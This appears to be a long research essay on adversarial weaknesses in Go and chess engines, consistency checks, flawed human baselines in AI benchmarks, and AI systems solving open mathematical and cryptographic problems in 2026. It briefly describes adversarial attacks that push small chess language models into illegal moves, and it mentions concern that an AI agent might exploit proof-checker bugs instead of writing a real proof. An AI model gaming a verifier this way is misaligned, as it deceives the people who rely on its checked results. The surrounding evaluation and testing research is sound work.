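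KataGo has meanwhile continued to improve at ordinary Go. According to its training website, the current run had produced more than 95 million games by July 2026. The site rates networks by their games against a variety of other KataGo networks, partly to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. It warns that the ratings may still be slightly inflated because no other programs take part.

KataGo has now adopted transformers. A May 2026 release included experimental code for training them, but KataGo's playing engine could not yet run the resulting networks. Finished transformer networks followed that summer. An announcement from the Go analysis website AI Sensei, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

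Tseng and colleagues did not attack these networks. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, and their own transformer had far less training than KataGo's main networks. It is therefore unknown whether a newly trained attacker could beat the 2026 networks, but neither the switch to transformers nor the higher ratings are good reasons to expect the attacker to fail.

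## Chess positions that engines misjudge

Nobody has published an attack on a top chess engine comparable to the ring attack on KataGo. Researchers have instead looked for individual positions that engines misjudge, either by composing positions or by generating many and checking the engines' evaluations. They have found errors that a club player can recognise, even though no person can beat these engines in ordinary play. It is much less clear whether an opponent could use such errors to win.

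### Fortresses and blocked positions

In a fortress, a side with much less material can hold a draw indefinitely. In a blocked position, the opposing pawns stop each other from advancing, and neither side's pieces can get through.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) collects 53 positions of these kinds and names the set after the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed two of them. In one of Penrose's puzzles, White has a king and five pawns, and Black has a king, five pawns, a knight and three bishops. All three bishops move on light squares, but White's pawns stand on dark ones. Black's king, knight and two of the bishops are stuck behind the pawns. White just moves the king back and forth, and Black can't make progress.

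An engine looks ahead a limited number of moves, then estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches. Three extra bishops almost always win, so the estimates favour Black. In a fortress, every line ends with the extra bishops still on the board, so a deeper search often returns the same wrong estimate. The game is a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but an engine may have to look 100 half-moves ahead to reach that draw.

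A chess engine can also miss losses that occur beyond the depth of its search. UC Irvine's lecture notes *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) describe a program that gives away pawns to delay the capture of a trapped bishop. The program still loses the bishop, but only after the point where its search stops.

Programmers can add rules for particular fortresses, but a contributor to the forum thread *Endgame fortress handling* argues that there are too many types to cover this way. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) proposes a method that uses an ordinary engine's search to detect fortresses, but the method is only partly automatic.

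### AlphaZero on the Penrose set

Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on their collection. To solve a puzzle, the program had to search the position and correctly judge it a win, a draw or a loss. A small version of AlphaZero solved 3.6% of the set with a million simulations per position. The researchers then started half of its training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the answers, and it solved 96.2%.

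The engine did not generalize well to new kinds of puzzle. When the researchers trained it on 36 randomly chosen puzzles, it solved 15 of the other 17. It solved only 2 of 17 when the test puzzles were Penrose's original position and its variants. Similarly, retraining KataGo fixed its weakness to the known rings but not to the ones that later attackers built.

The full version of AlphaZero solved 41% of the set with a million simulations and 45% with 100 million, so a hundred times more search made little difference. Stockfish 15 solved 57% with 20 minutes per position.

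The researchers chose these positions to confuse computers, so the percentages don't show how often engines misjudge positions in real games. A wrong evaluation may also have no effect on the result. In the puzzle with the three bishops, White has only two legal moves, and both draw. But in Penrose's original position, White draws only by moving the king to a light square. The small version's network predicted a win for White in that position, and its prediction after searching was a loss.

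Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that share one network. Nine of them earned an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from the others. On 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, ordinary AlphaZero solved 66%. The team solved 78% when a rule picked one player's answer without knowing the solution, and 84% when a correct answer from any player counted. So some of AlphaZero's failures are specific to one player, and a differently trained player may avoid them.

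In fast games, the team was also about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero when the researchers used earlier results to pick the best player for each opening. An opponent who has prepared for one player's blind spots would therefore not always face that player.

### Checking an engine against itself

Puzzles are useful only if somebody knows the answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) avoids this requirement by comparing a system's answers with each other. The paper uses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If the system's answers break the relation, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

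Chess has several such relations. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who should win. If White and Black swap positions and turns, their prospects swap too. Without pawns or castling, no move depends on the board's orientation, so rotating or reflecting the position doesn't change either side's prospects. An evaluation should also stay about the same after the engine's own recommended move, because it was already based on best play.

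Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with a search of 400 positions per evaluation. Leela scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation changed by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
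| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The boards without pawns were random arrangements of pieces, and the other positions came from master games. In one of those games, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

More search made Leela more consistent. Playing its recommended move changed its evaluation by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions without search, 0.2% at 400 nodes and 0.03% at 3,200. Random sampling misses many of the worst errors. At 1,600 nodes, about 0.01% of random boards without pawns produced an evaluation difference above 0.75. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the boards with the largest differences, raised that share to between 0.08% and 0.2%.

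An engine can pass these checks and still be wrong. For example, one that mistook every fortress for a win could give the same wrong answer each time the board was reflected.

Méndez and others had earlier found similar inconsistencies in Stockfish, but they searched only 10 half-moves deep. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the study with deeper searches and more positions from real games, and most of the inconsistencies disappeared. In one position from a Carlsen game, Stockfish at depth 20 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. After the researchers swapped the sides, it put the same player ahead by 2.17. From depth 25 onwards, the two evaluations agreed closely. The researchers also searched 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every position they found no more inconsistencies beyond a certain depth.

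They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves, which changes when the board is reflected. They call this a feature of the search, not a bug. That seems right as a description of the code, but one of the two evaluations at depth 20 was still badly wrong. Engine tests should therefore run at the depth people use. The strong players they interviewed generally wanted at least depth 25 or 30 for serious analysis.

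*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) gives another example of how misleading a shallow search can be. In Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, none of the three starting positions with the highest evaluations at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

Consistency checks are most useful where nobody can look up the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of cases the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. When they asked for quantities that can only move in one direction over time, such as a sprint record, 16% of the series of answers strongly violated that pattern.

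The researchers also asked the older model GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but approved it after they made the suspect's criminal record worse. These models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The method still applies, and it can reveal errors in forecasts years before the events happen.

### Harmless stones on a Go board

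Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, used a related idea in Go. They added one or two stones to positions from recorded games, and used a stronger search by KataGo to check that the stones did not change who was winning and that the best move was still good. They then looked for altered positions in which a program with less search went wrong.

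Researchers took positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, added stones meant to make no difference to the game, and tested the Go program KataGo on them with 50 simulations per move. In 11 of the games, they found a position where KataGo badly misjudged who was winning, and in 13 they found one where it chose a move that cut its chances of winning by at least 50 percentage points. Amateurs recognised 90% of a sample of the added stones as meaningless after a short look, and could confirm about 70% of the bad moves that programs chose after searching.

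These success rates are less alarming than they sound, because each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average and a single failure among them was enough to count. KataGo also ran only 50 simulations. Wang and colleagues later estimated that it surpasses the best human player at around 128 visits, so it may not have been superhuman at this setting.

The usual objection to such positions is that they don't arise in play. It is strong here because the method adds either one stone of each colour or one stone and a pass. KataGo would itself have to waste a turn to reach the altered position in a game, and an opponent can't force it to. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to guide a program into the positions they found.

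### From a misjudged position to a lost game

An engine's error in one position can be exploited only if an opponent can steer games to that position and the error then makes the engine lose points. The ring attack on KataGo meets both conditions, because the attacker builds the ring with legal moves and wins by capturing it. Most of the chess evidence shows only that engines make errors in certain positions.

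Ordinary games seldom lead to the errors that Fluri and colleagues found. At 400 nodes, playing Leela's recommended move changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.03% of positions from master games. If Leela makes 40 decisions in a game, each with this independent chance of error, about 1.2% of games would contain one. A person playing normally would hardly notice. An opponent who could cause such errors in half of games would have a serious advantage, but the consistency checks don't test whether anyone can.

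How much a misjudgment affects the result depends on the kind of error. An engine that mistakes a fortress for a win may still draw, as it would have anyway. It loses half a point if it gave up a winning position to reach the fortress, or if it takes too many risks trying to break through and turns the draw into a defeat.

In 2008, Hikaru Nakamura got Rybka, then the top engine, to take such risks. According to Zahavy and colleagues, he closed the position and offered sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard and lost. He won by leading a superhuman engine into a kind of position it misjudged. Such successes became rarer as engines improved. Zahavy and colleagues' more recent example is Nakamura's draw against the chess bot Mittens, in which he used similar tactics.

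### Language models that play or judge chess

Researchers have exploited errors to defeat much weaker chess players. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small language models on records of chess games. Their attacker plays White. On each turn, it picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply, and it wins if the model plays an illegal move.

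None of the 24 models always played legally. One, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the moves the model predicted as most likely. This rose to 67% against random legal moves and 97% against the attacker. A tester who saw only the first kind of game would greatly overestimate how reliably the model followed the rules.

Larger models also evaluate equivalent positions inconsistently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 boards without pawns, before and after rotating each board 180 degrees. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for at most 53 of the 500 pairs. In many replies, the model wrongly called the rotated position illegal.

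The most accurate of the six still differed from Stockfish by an average of 3.3 pawns, so these results are evidence about weak judges of chess, not superhuman ones. They also don't apply to every system built on a language model. Hu and colleagues cite work by Schultz and others in which language models combined with search reached grandmaster level.

### What the lack of a chess exploit shows

The lack of a known exploit is good evidence of robustness only if people have searched hard for one. Fluri and colleagues used 73.5 days of computing on a single graphics card for all their experiments with Leela. Training the ring attacker in Go took about 30 times as much computing time, though on an older card. Fluri and colleagues were also looking for inconsistent evaluations, and did not train an attacker to win games.

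Strong players have spent decades looking for ways to beat chess engines, and engine developers now offer prizes in odds matches. This informal search is some evidence that the engines have no easily exploited weakness, but Go professionals had used KataGo for years without finding the ring weakness.

Some evidence suggests that an exploit would be harder to find in chess than in Go. The known inconsistencies in chess engines shrink quickly with more search, while the ring attack still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Zahavy and colleagues also suggest that chess may be largely transitive, meaning mostly free of rock-paper-scissors loops, because more sophisticated ways of choosing training opponents didn't help their players. But researchers had expected strong Go programs to be mostly free of such loops too.

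A chess exploit might also produce draws instead of wins. Suppose a club player learned to block the position against Stockfish and drew every game. Given the rating gap, we would expect the player to score near zero, so a score of 50% would be a remarkable failure for the engine. But if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, the player would only have matched the value of the game, and the results would not show exploitability in the formal sense. Anyone who trains an attacker against a chess engine should therefore count its draws as well as its wins.

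## Benchmark scores and human baselines

Outside games, researchers usually test an AI system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. They compare its score with a human baseline, the score that some group of people got on the same test. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, citing a 2025 paper by Wei and others, that researchers by convention consider a problem solved once the best system passes that baseline without human help. The human score therefore matters as much as the system's, but researchers have often measured it much less carefully.

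### SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a short piece of the paragraph. GLUE, from 2018, averages scores on nine tests of English.

In July 2019, about a year after the GLUE benchmark appeared, the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. But GLUE also had a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to test particular kinds of reasoning. Systems scored 0.42 on this set and people scored 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports both results and introduces a harder replacement for GLUE.

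Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE less than two years after the benchmark's release. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), DeBERTa averaged 90.3 to the baseline's 89.8 but did not lead on every task. By 2023, the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and thirtieth on the leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer.

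Many language systems of this period relied on shortcuts that stopped working when the questions changed. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) collect examples in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* In one common task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, seemed nearly as good as people at this, but it was using cues in the wording, and its accuracy fell to chance or below on pairs where those cues were misleading. Other systems did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because the crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions had often just added a negative word.

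Current models are far more consistent, though they still make some elementary mistakes. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeats and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result on this stricter measure, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

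Some of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries with a 97% chance of success each will all succeed only 89% of the time. The questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a prompt that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. Like the Penrose chess positions, the exam shows that certain errors exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

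### How researchers obtained the human scores

Tedeschi and colleagues also found that most of the human baselines came from crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. The table lists five of the SuperGLUE tasks and, for each, the highest score among the five best systems.

| Task | Share of test people answered | Practice | Pay per hour | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
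| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 3% | 30 examples | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC (questions on several sentences) | 100% | not stated | not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news stories) | 100% | guidelines only | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE (does a statement follow from a text?) | 17% | 20 examples | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same twice?) | 21% | not stated | not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |

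The systems had much more practice than the people they were compared with. BoolQ provides 9,427 training questions and ReCoRD about 101,000. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that paying the human participants $3.60 an hour helps explain the gap between human and system scores on ReCoRD. This is plausible, but nobody repeated the test with better pay.

The human samples were also small. People answered only 100 BoolQ questions and got 89% right, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 81% to 94%, which includes the best system's 92.4%. The same problem affects tasks on which people seem to be ahead. People got all 100 questions right on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but their true accuracy could still be as low as 96%, which is below the best system's 99.4%.

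For RTE, researchers asked five people each question and took the majority answer, which made the human score harder to beat. If their mistakes are independent, five people who are each right 79% of the time produce a correct majority about 93.6% of the time, which is the human score in the table. A system that only equals this score could be far better than any of the five. For WiC, researchers averaged the scores of individuals. SuperGLUE's overall human baseline therefore combines individual scores with majority-vote scores.

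Errors in the answer key lower the human score. One BoolQ passage recommends shower gel as a substitute for shampoo, but according to the key, washing your hair with it is bad. A MultiRC question offers both "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass" as answers, and the key marks the first true and the second false. If a fraction e of the answers in a yes/no key are wrong, someone who makes no mistakes scores 1 − e. A system can beat that score only by reproducing errors in the key, which it may learn to do if the answers to its training questions contain similar errors.

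A study of GLUE by Nangia and Bowman suggests that systems had learned quirks of the data. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions on which five people all agreed, the gap between human and system scores shifted by more than three points on average in people's favour. That is partly automatic, because they selected the questions by human agreement. But on some tasks the systems scored lower on these clearer questions than on the full test, which is hard to explain unless they had learned such quirks.

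Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that claims of superhuman language understanding had no good support. Nobody had run a fair comparison, so they don't claim that people were better either. They recommend, among other things, that researchers train and pay human participants properly and publish each person's answers, so others can work out how the best and worst participants did.

### One score, several verdicts

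The choice of comparison group can change whether a system counts as superhuman, even if every score is accurate. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists score about 65% in their own field and experts from other fields score 34%, according to Codesota's *reasoning benchmarks*, an unofficial list of results. A system that scored 75% would outperform both groups, but one that scored 50% would outperform only the experts from other fields.

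| Comparison group | Group's score | System with 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, if guessing | 25% | far ahead |
| Average expert from another field | 34% | far ahead |
| Average specialist | 65% | ahead |
| Majority answer of five specialists | about 76% | about level |
| Best of 20 specialists | about 84% | behind |

The first score assumes four options per question. The last two scores are calculated, not measured. The majority score assumes that each specialist has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. The best specialist's score assumes that individual scores vary around 65% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

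This system can accurately be described as better than experts, or as worse than good experts. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 91.9%, which Codesota lists for April 2026, exceeds every human baseline in the table. By the same calculation, a majority vote would need 21 specialists to beat that score.

Pooling experts' answers doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose specialists are right 95% of the time on half the questions but only 35% of the time on the other half, where most of them choose the same wrong answer. Their average score is 65%. The majority answer of five specialists is right on nearly all of the first half but on only 24% of the second, for a total of 62%. Researchers who want to compare a system with a group of experts therefore have to test the group.

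### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI considers GPQA and MMLU, an older test covering many subjects, of little use for tracking progress because models do so well on them. With the Center for AI Safety, the company built a much harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced its 2,500 questions. Scale Labs says that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and experts then reviewed them in two rounds.

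In early 2025 the best model scored 8% on the full exam, partly because the organisers had removed the questions that leading models could answer. Scores have since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images, in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

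The answer key has been a problem here too. According to Wikipedia's article on the exam, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. If so, someone who answered every one of those questions correctly would score only about 70% on them.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) is one of two projects that have tried to correct errors in Humanity's Last Exam. Experts checked each problem, answer and explanation separately, and could also recheck a question if several strong models all failed it. These rechecks are a sensible way to find errors, but they are less likely to catch a wrong answer in the key when the models give the same wrong answer.

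The exam's makers issued their own revision, HLE-Diamond, in 2026, with 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. In October, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that models take this version without tools and that 272 of its questions include images, so the scores are not comparable with the company's earlier ones.

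Neither the original exam nor Artificial Analysis's description of HLE-Diamond includes a measured human score. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which the exam's makers published in January 2026, describes a marked gap between models and the "expert human frontier". That frontier is the combined knowledge of the people who wrote the questions, each of whom knew the answers to their own. No single person could come close to it across dozens of subjects. Today's best models would almost certainly beat any individual who sat the whole exam, but nobody has measured how specialists would do in their own subjects, so we don't know whether models would beat them there.

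### Experts with the same budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) has a much better human baseline. It measures how well someone plans experiments in AI research and interprets the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before they started.

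People and models worked under the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics card and 120 hours in total. Both described their experiments to the same AI programmer, which wrote and ran the code, so differences in their coding skill don't affect the results.

The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 1.7, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not be better than the experts. Both models refused one task, which Jaffe and Sherburn left out of their results.

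The method favours people in one respect, because it compares the best human attempt with the model's average over six attempts. But there were only about three experts per task, and the best of three is probably not the best in the field. The interval reflects variation between tasks and between runs, but not the choice of experts. The experts also had to plan their experiments without AI, so the result doesn't show how a model compares with a researcher who uses one.

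Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends come from the same experiments, so quoting only one can make progress look four or five times faster or slower than the other would suggest.

### What a score means for a machine

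Even a fair comparison can mislead if the test measures something different in machines than in people. Burden gives the example of a dog, which would score zero on a written intelligence test partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. Conversely, a machine can pass a test without the abilities that people need to pass it. Burden has this worry about language models that pass the bar exam, and it applies equally to medical exams.

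Burden would prefer evaluators to measure capabilities instead of percentages. A system's score of 80% on a set of mazes depends on how hard the mazes are, and anyone can raise it by adding easy ones. The size of the largest maze the system reliably solves does not depend on the set, and it also helps predict which new mazes the system can handle. This works well for mazes, but it is much less clear what the equivalent of size would be for legal work.

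Scores can also mislead because of contamination: a system may have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. Tedeschi and colleagues cite the language model BART, whose accuracy on a set of questions fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. When Artificial Analysis revised its own knowledge test, it removed 600 questions that it had published. On the coding test FrontierCode, it gives no credit for attempts in which a model appears to have looked up the solution. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret, which protects against contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair.

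A test becomes saturated when the best systems answer nearly everything correctly, so that the remaining differences mostly reflect luck and errors in the answer key. Evaluators often respond by removing easy questions. For example, Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, a physics test, after dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. The models can be told apart again on the harder subset, but their scores are lower even though they haven't changed. If people had taken the full test, their score couldn't be validly compared with the models' scores on the subset.

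### What benchmarks can still do

Despite these problems, benchmarks have been very useful for developing AI. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. In 2012, for example, a neural network easily beat other programs on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, which started the rapid growth of deep learning.

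That result didn't depend on a human baseline. To find out which of two programs is better, researchers can give both the whole test under the same conditions, and errors in the answer key often lower both scores. Comparing a program with people is much harder, because people differ in skill, get tired and need a reason to try.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that testing AI on its own encourages developers to replace people, and that evaluators should also measure how much a system improves people's performance. A system's solo score is a poor guide to that improvement. In work they cite by Bansal and others, making a model more accurate on its own could make the human–AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong. In another study they cite, by Woelfle and others, people and AI together assessed medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better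 than either alone.

One objection to these tests is their cost, since each needs human participants. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing the AI alone first, then with simulated users, and with real people only when a system is close to release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably underrepresent human biases and tiredness, which are among the main reasons to test with people.

Tests of a person and an AI system working together can't establish that the system is superhuman, because the person contributes to the result. But they can compare the system alone with an expert using it, which most benchmarks don't do. A system that beats an unaided expert may still lose to the same expert using the system, and replacing the expert would then make the results worse.

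## Solving problems that people had failed to solve

If experts have tried for years to answer a question and failed, a system that answers it correctly has done something none of them managed, so evaluators don't need to recruit a comparison group to measure a human baseline. Contamination is also less of a worry, because the system can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found.

### The Riemann hypothesis and how people checked it

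In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and his hypothesis implies that the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly √x. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a weaker result from one of its models, which rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8 and gives a bound of roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, this bound is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis.

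Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

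1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof-checking programs, some by outside developers and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

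The first and third checks are necessary because a valid proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. The fourth protects against bugs in the checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by the creator of one of these checkers, reports that AI models helped people find several such bugs earlier in the year. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. His own checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

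In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports repeating the main checks at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that others can do the same. Match results and benchmark scores rarely get this much scrutiny.

### Successes and attempts

One verified proof is enough to show that Claude and Alpöge could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody produces a valid proof of this length by luck. By contrast, a Go player can win four games out of five against an equal opponent by luck.

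But the proof doesn't show how often Claude succeeds. A system can produce a famous proof whether it solves 1% or 90% of the hard problems it attempts. The proof also doesn't show what Claude does when it fails. It might admit that it has no answer, or it might write a convincing argument with a mistake in it.

Outsiders need to know how many attempts failed to estimate a success rate, but companies have little reason to announce failures. In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions it announced. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, the success rate was about 2%.

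OpenAI has since been more open. It consulted an independent group of mathematicians and released 722 papers on 372 problems in October, along with the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, broke the release down four days later:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 4,000 attempted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released a result | 372 | 9.3% |
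| OpenAI considers the problem fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof came with the result | about 156 | 3.9% |

By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, a check that the Riemann proof passed thoroughly.

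Even 5.9% is a very high success rate for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, though it is far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Both figures may be right, since a success rate depends on the choice of problems. A company that reports a success rate should therefore also publish the list of problems, including those its model failed to solve.

The cost of each result should include the failed attempts. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000. But there were almost 11 attempts for each result. If the failed attempts used as much computation as the successful ones, each result took the equivalent of about 32 hours and cost $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap.

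If a problem is chosen in advance, it can't have been selected because AI solved it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says it had been reasonable to ask whether the famous problems AI was solving just happened to be easy for it. But people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the problem whose solution would matter most, and a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence than one result picked out of 372, though it is still one problem.

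### When one success is enough

For some purposes the success rate hardly matters. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles the work of an attack, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

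The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to dispute the attack, withdrew the scheme the next day.

HAWK would be just as weak if Claude had first failed against a hundred other schemes. Those failures would matter to anyone judging whether the other schemes are safe. If an attacker finds only one in twenty of the weaknesses that exist, its failure to find one in a scheme is weak evidence that the scheme has none.

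A low success rate also matters less when a reliable check can filter out the failures. If tries are independent, a system that succeeds once in 20 tries has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50. In practice tries aren't independent, because some problems are too hard for the system however often it tries. In mathematics, proofs written in Lean can be checked by software, so failed attempts can be safely discarded. Someone who has to act on every answer without a check will also act on the wrong ones.

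### Benchmarks without an answer key

A benchmark can measure the success rate directly if its makers fix the questions first and count every attempt. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *UQ* with 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million questions and kept the 33,916 that had no answers at all, were at least two years old, and met criteria for views and votes. Language models then judged whether each one was clear, difficult and objectively answerable, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

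Nobody knows the correct answers, so other models screen the proposed ones first. A model may judge an answer several times, or check whether it fits the question. To pass, an answer may need favourable verdicts in most of these judgments or in all of them. Human experts then examine the answers that pass.

Nie and colleagues tested models on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key, and found that as models improved, their ability to judge answers rose faster than their ability to produce them. They use this screening to rule out bad answers before people spend time on them, and acknowledge that it is still often wrong.

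In August 2025 the best model passed the screening on 15% of the questions, but this is not the share it answered correctly, because wrong answers can pass too. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are right, and the screening passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 11.6% of all answers pass, and only about one in six of those is right. Experts did find some correct answers among those that passed, but the 15% figure depends heavily on how many wrong answers got through.

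An unanswered question may also be one that few experts tried to answer. Its votes and views show that people were interested, but not that anyone spent a month on it. Mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years despite serious attempts, so solving it is much better evidence that a system did something people could not.

First Proof (2026), a benchmark of research mathematics, instead used ten problems that people had already solved, with solutions of at most 12 pages. Over two days in October, 30 experts graded the anonymised AI solutions. Wrong answers lost points, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they couldn't solve it. No person helped the systems during the test.

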